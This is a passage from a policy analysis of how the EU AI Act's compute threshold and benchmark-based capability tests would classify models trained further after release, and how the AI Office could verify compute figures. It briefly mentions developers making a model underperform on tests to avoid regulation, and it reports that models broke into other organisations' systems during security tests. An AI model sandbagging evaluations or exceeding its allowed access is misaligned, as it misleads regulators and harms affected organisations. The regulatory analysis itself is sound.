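The last two benchmarks are a set of hard mathematics problems and a set of short programming tasks. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best separates the models. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model chosen by the regulator. The paper's example of a reference model is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

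In a trial with 33 models, nine reached this score. One of them was DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the first rule of thumb, its training compute was 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was far above the threshold, scored only 0.52.

The ranking was fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of about 5 percentage points to the benchmark results, some 96% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. A mistake in running the test distorted the ranking far more. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. DeepSeek had made R1 by further training the base version of V3, which came fifth, so a regulator that trusted the result would have concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model much worse. Hobbhahn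 and colleagues acknowledge the error and describe the trial as a proof of concept.

They recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. By July 2025 they already considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. If the regulator set the cut-off at 2.79, the score of o1-preview (an early version of o1), only two of the 33 models would pass.

To save money, a provider could stop testing early. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and neither would one that passed that mark but then scored below 40% on GPQA Diamond or 45% on MATH level 5. The full proposal has six benchmarks, including two made up of longer programming and machine-learning tasks. Its rough limits for each benchmark are $1,000 to run and three days of work for one skilled person. At those limits, running all six would cost $6,000 and take 18 working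 days.

### The capability route already in the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model already belongs in the systemic-risk class if suitable tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. Using more than 10^25 FLOP in training only creates a presumption that it does. The Act doesn't specify a benchmark or passing score, though under recital 111 the compute threshold should be supplemented with benchmarks.

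The Commission can also designate a model by decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, compute, capabilities, types of input and output, and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. A popular model could therefore qualify with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

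This route could cover a fine-tune that uses little compute but has large effects, but the Commission or the panel would first have to notice the model. A provider whose total compute is well below the threshold would not have to notify the Commission on that basis. If the Commission did designate the model, the decision should become public, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models.

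### The running example under both rules

Suppose the model in the running example scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 40% on GPQA Diamond, 45% on MATH level 5 and 85% on HumanEval at release. This gives it a capability score of 0.60. The developer's reinforcement learning then adds 26% to the model's compute and two points to each benchmark result, which raises the capability score to 0.80.

Suppose the developer instead used 4.2×10^23 FLOP, which is 5% of the original compute but a thousand times that of the ordinary fine-tune described earlier. This run teaches the model to reason at length. Its scores rise by 29 points on GPQA Diamond (science questions) and 45 points on MATH level 5 (hard mathematics), the same gains that o1 made over GPT-4o. The capability score becomes 2.58. Suppose also that the profile distance is 3.0.

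| | Large run, small change | Small run, large change |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 2.2×10^24 (26%) | 4.2×10^23 (5%) |
| Total compute | 1.06×10^25 | 8.8×10^24 |
| EU compute threshold | Above | Below |
| One-third criterion, if another company did the training | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Profile distance, with a cut-off of 1 | 0.4: same model | 3.0: new model |
| Capability score, with GPT-4o's 0.99 as the cut-off | 0.80: below | 2.58: above |

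The compute threshold imposes the heavier duties on the model that barely improved and misses the one that improved a lot. The behavioural tests classify both models correctly, provided that the testers allow enough tokens for the model to finish its answers. If they allowed too few, as happened with DeepSeek-R1, the tests would also miss the model that improved a lot. And if the regulator moved the cut-off to o1-preview's 2.79, that model would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, even though its answers had not changed.

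The behavioural tests can also overstate a model's capability. Training a model on the benchmark questions would raise its score without making it much more capable in practice. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have no reason to do this and would be more likely to make the model underperform. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions for either purpose and let a regulator's better result override the provider's. They also point out that developers have a commercial reason to avoid low scores, which are bad advertising.

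For a model already in use, the strongest argument for a behavioural rule is that a regulator with access to the model can repeat a benchmark without seeing any training records. Running a benchmark takes more work than calculating training compute, which a developer with good records can do in minutes. But an outsider may need meters, replays or access to the data centre to check the developer's figure.

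A company can plan for a compute limit more easily than for a test of changed behaviour. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, says that companies must anticipate which modifications will bring new obligations. A company modifying a model knows its compute budget before training starts, but may not know how much the model's behaviour will change.

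### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Erben and colleagues list further objections from her essay: smaller models often outperform larger ones, the chosen numbers have no clear scientific basis, and a count of training compute ignores data quality. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on the essay, recommends additional criteria, thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting. Cohere builds AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how they are regulated.

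Hooker's factual claim has held up well, since some models have gained a lot of capability from little compute and others have gained little from a lot. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but defend it as a first filter. A regulator may want a developer to protect the weights from theft during training, when there is no finished model to test. They also doubt that evaluations are reliable enough to serve as the first filter. A model can fail a test of an ability it has, small changes in wording can alter the results, and researchers disagree about what an adequate evaluation is.

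Heim and Koessler want the threshold only as a first filter, so they would mainly attach light duties to it, such as notification and closer study, and let developers drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. This makes the compute rule's error with the large run in the table tolerable, because the developer would mainly have to show that little had changed. The filter still misses the small run, which falls below the threshold.

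For such cases, Erben and colleagues point to the Commission's power to designate smaller models by capability. This leaves the hardest cases to capability testing, which they describe as inaccurate and easy to circumvent. Relying on that power is still reasonable if only a few models need testing, but someone has to choose which ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose starting with a single run of MMLU-Pro, which may be cheap enough to screen many models below the threshold.

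Heim and Koessler also suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than the level of concern, to leave room for future improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. They expected these methods to improve models less than several generations of larger models would. By one measure, however, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to a 21-fold increase in compute, so a tenfold margin would not have covered it.

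Both rules are hard to apply to models that improve by reasoning for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a threshold also counted the compute used to produce answers, a model's legal status would depend on how people use it. Erben and colleagues would leave that compute out because the developer doesn't control it. The result of a behavioural test also depends on how long the regulator lets the model reason.

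The argument from timing is also weaker for released models than for new ones. Before a first training run, compute is almost the only thing a regulator can measure. Once a model is on the market, the regulator can test it and compare each new version with the last.

### Using compute or time to trigger new tests

A rule can also use compute to determine when a model is tested, and the test results to determine what happens next. For example, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better training methods. It also called for evaluations every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

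In the running example, a fourfold increase in raw compute would bring the total to 3.4×10^25 FLOP, so neither run would trigger a test. The small run might count as a fourfold increase in effective compute, but the developer would probably have to test the model to find out. The three-month rule would cover both runs, with a delay of up to three months.

A fixed schedule also suits models that change continuously, like Cursor's, because testing every version would be impractical. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend repeating evaluations periodically and for each new model family, but not for every minor version.

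The AI Act has a different rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. These systems can keep learning after release without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and had them assessed. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered a similar rule for general-purpose models, but they know of no technique that can guarantee how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

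Regular testing can cost much less than training. At the limits Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, running all six benchmarks four times a year would cost $24,000, plus staff time. At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, the small training run in the example would cost about $300,000. A thorough search for dangerous capabilities takes far more work than running six benchmarks, so a developer or regulator could reserve it for models whose scores had jumped.

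## How would a regulator check a model already on the market?

In the EU, a regulator would mainly have to ask the provider. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand training records, examine models and seek fines for misleading answers. It can ask without first showing that a model has probably crossed the threshold, so even weak evidence from a drift check can prompt a request that turns up a decisive record. Training that leaves no outward sign is harder to catch, because nobody outside the company has a particular reason to ask about it.

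### What the AI Office can demand

Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A national authority that suspects a provider of breaking those rules would have to ask the Commission to act.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request a provider's technical documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The additional information matters more for checking compute, because it can include the scheduler logs, checkpoints and records of generated samples that the standard documentation leaves out. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect or incomplete answer. The AI Office can also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is sent.

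Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The office can use this power if the answers to an information request were insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class. If a provider places its model below the threshold, the model normally isn't in that class, so the office would have to ask for records before it could demand special access. It can still test any public model as an ordinary customer.

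The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests, so that the provider can't study the questions. But the regulation doesn't mention the clusters that trained the model, so the office would probably rely on Article 91 for evidence about training.

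It is less clear whether the AI Office can interview employees. The law firm Orrick (2024) read the Act as giving the Commission no direct power to conduct interviews or inspections, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. Orrick's exception may explain the difference, since the AI Office also supervises some AI systems whose provider made the underlying model.

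Article 93 allows the Commission to request changes, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. A provider can also be liable for a misleading answer about a model, even if the model turns out to be below the threshold.

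The Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before imposing a fine. It normally has five years to act, but each request for information restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years. A developer that deletes its logs soon after training could therefore have trouble defending its figures later. The Commission can also order urgent measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage. A disputed compute total alone would hardly meet that condition.

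California and New York depend heavily on what developers publish and report. In California, the main disclosure duties arise when a developer deploys a model, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on how the law treats unreleased models. A report on a modified model could alert state officials to further training, but a developer that wrongly believed its model was below 10^26 operations would not publish one.

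### The first requests

The EU's information requests of 24 August 2026 went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). They were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties.

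The Commission did not name the recipients. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, but none of the three immediately replied when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but that others had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

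Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described the questions as mostly about safety and copyright. Neither official mentioned training compute or training after release. The requests may still have covered these topics, but neither appears to have been a priority.

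In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. On 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission sent both companies more questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' response, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

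Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes these questions and an open letter from three civil society groups and several politicians and researchers. The letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including figures for compute use.

### Staff and reports from insiders

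The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). McNeil reports that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to monitor companies. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. The office has more than 30 companies to question about many subjects, so it could probably investigate only a few compute totals in depth and needs good reasons for choosing which models to check.

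Some of those reasons may come from outside the office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced three channels and promised to treat the information confidentially:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the office supervises |
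| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | The provider of that model |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or models | Possible violations of the Act |

The Whistleblower Tool is the most useful of the three for checking a compute threshold, because an employee who schedules training jobs may know exactly how much compute a change to a model took. A downstream company can see that the model has changed but rarely knows how much compute was used.

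### The running example as a case

Suppose the developer in the running example has finished its reinforcement learning and released the improved version without notifying the Commission. The developer forgot to count the compute used to generate the attempts, so it believes the total is 9.6×10^24 FLOP. The AI Office has no fixed procedure for this case, but given its powers, it would probably proceed as follows.

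| Step | Enough to settle whether the model crossed | Enough only to justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test | Nothing | Changed answers or a jump in scores |
| Request for the total and lineage | An admitted total above 10^25, or a well-documented one below 7.7×10^24 | A total close to the threshold, or one without a breakdown |
| Comparison of estimates | Complete token counts for every stage, supported by the chip-hours | Chip-hours that the declared training doesn't explain |
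| Cloud company's data | Too few chip-hours to reach the threshold even at full speed | Enough chip-hours to reach it |
| Evaluation with special access | Checks that confirm the training record and account for other work | A mismatch between the record and the weights |

The case begins when a drift check finds that the model's log probabilities have changed and its score on a benchmark has risen by two points. A new system prompt could explain the first result, and better tools could explain the second. The office can still ask what changed, because Article 91 doesn't require evidence of a violation.

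In a good first request, the office would ask for the total training compute, the compute of each training stage, the calculation method and its uncertainty, and the number of parameters. It would also ask for the number of training tokens and generated tokens, including discarded ones, and the chip-hours for each job. To establish the model's lineage, it would ask for hashes of the old and new weights and the contracts that show who did the training and for whom.

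If the hashes showed that the weights hadn't changed since release, the office could rule out further training of the version in use. It might still question the original figure of 8.4×10^24 FLOP, which is close enough to the threshold that an ordinary estimation error could put the true total on the other side.

In this case the hashes differ, and the developer reports 9.6×10^24 FLOP. The developer also declares 2 trillion training tokens and 2.24 million chip-hours for the new training. From the chip-hours, the office estimates 1.06×10^25 FLOP, about 10% more than the declared total. Honest estimates often differ by more than that, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the declaration is false.

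The breakdown of chip-hours is more informative. At 40% utilisation, updating the weights on 2 trillion tokens takes 0.84 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.40 million unexplained. The office can then ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. If the developer produces a log of 5 trillion generated tokens, adding the missing 1.0×10^24 FLOP brings the total to 1.06×10^25 FLOP. The developer's own records would show that the model had crossed the threshold, so the office would not need cloud data.

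If the developer has no such log, or says the remaining hours went into serving users, the office needs an independent figure. Article 91 applies to the model's provider and doesn't mention cloud companies, so the office could require the developer to hand over its invoices and ask the developer to have the cloud company confirm them. If the cloud company recorded more hours than the developer declared, the developer might face a fine for an incorrect answer before anyone settled the total. Even if the hours matched, the office would not know what the chips were used for.

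The office could then use Article 92 to demand access to the model. The Commission treats all versions as one model, so it could argue that this access includes the saved checkpoints. Experts could replay parts of the training, with the limitations described earlier. The office would probably have to send another request under Article 91 to get the training data and logs.

Once the office establishes that the total is above 10^25 FLOP, the heavier duties apply unless the developer can rebut the Act's presumption. Any fine for the late notification would depend on whether the omission was intentional or negligent. A company that had the log but ignored the generated tokens would have a weak defence.

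If missing records prevent the office from establishing a model's total training compute, that doesn't prove the model crossed the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, but a model that barely improved would be a poor candidate. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider with new evidence ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

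The case could stop at the first request if another company did the reinforcement learning. The powers in Articles 91 and 101 apply to providers, and a company that adds 26% to the original compute presumably isn't one under the one-third criterion. The original provider has to answer, but may know nothing about the later training. To question the other company, the Commission would probably have to treat it as a provider anyway, and the small change in scores would weaken the Commission's argument for doing so.

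### When nothing looks different

Now suppose the developer trains the new version on 1,000 chips for 93 days and releases it only at the end. Total training compute crosses the threshold around day 68, so the two-week notification period ends by day 82 at the latest. Customers keep using the old weights for another 11 days, so outside tests can't reveal the missed deadline.

If a company trains a model further after release and the training affects abilities that nobody tests, an outsider with access only to the service would have no reason to suspect that the model had crossed the compute threshold. The company's running total of training compute would show the crossing, as would a report from someone who had seen the training plan or logs.

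A whistleblower's statement that the company "trained the model a lot" would justify a request but would not establish the total compute. With a configuration file, the step counter from a checkpoint and the number of generated tokens, the office could calculate the added compute itself and ask for the matching records by name. It would still have to confirm that the documents were genuine and belonged to the model in question.

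The office could also look for cases that providers haven't reported. Twice a year, it could ask for an updated figure from every provider whose last reported total was, say, between 5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. This would add one question to the kind of letter it sent in August. To answer honestly, a provider that had lost track of its compute would have to recalculate it. A provider could lie, but it would risk a fine.

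### Keeping a running total

The rules imply that a provider near the threshold needs an internal record of its compute, because the two-week period in Article 52 can start before the total crosses the threshold. The procedure below is inferred from these rules and does not describe any company's practice.

The company keeps one record for each model family, which includes every version descended from the same pre-training run. Before it approves a training job, it adds the job's planned compute to the record, including the compute for generating any samples it expects to discard. When the job ends, it replaces the planned figure with the measured one. If the job merges in another model's weights, the company also adds the compute used to produce those weights. It can enter ordinary fine-tunes in monthly batches, since 100 of the size described earlier add only 4.2×10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of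 the threshold.

The company also sets an alert below the threshold to allow for errors in its estimate:

alert level = threshold / (1 + estimation error)

With the 30% error that the Commission accepts, the alert level is 7.7×10^24 FLOP. The model in the running example was already above this at release, so the developer should have improved its compute estimate before planning more training. If better records reduce the error to 5%, the alert level rises to 9.5×10^24 FLOP.

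| Entry in the record | Added FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, measured | 8.4×10^24 | 8.4×10^24 |
| Generating attempts, planned | 1.0×10^24 | 9.4×10^24 |
| Updating the weights, planned | 1.2×10^24 | 1.06×10^25 |

The planned total is above both the alert level and the threshold, so approving the job would start the two-week notification period. Staying below the alert level would require cutting the job to about half its planned size.

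An alert is also useful for continuous training. If the reinforcement learning in the example had no planned end, the running total would reach the higher alert level around day 48, about 20 days before it crossed the threshold. That would give the company time to check the estimate and prepare the notification.

Separate branches of a model make the record harder to interpret. If the developer trained two specialised versions from the same release and spent 1.0×10^24 FLOP on each, either version would have a total of 9.4×10^24 FLOP. The original training and both branches would together total 1.04×10^25 FLOP. The Commission regards later versions as the same model, but it counts compute only if it contributes to that model's capabilities, and neither branch improves the other. A cautious developer would track both figures and ask the AI Office which one to use before the combined total reached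 the alert level.
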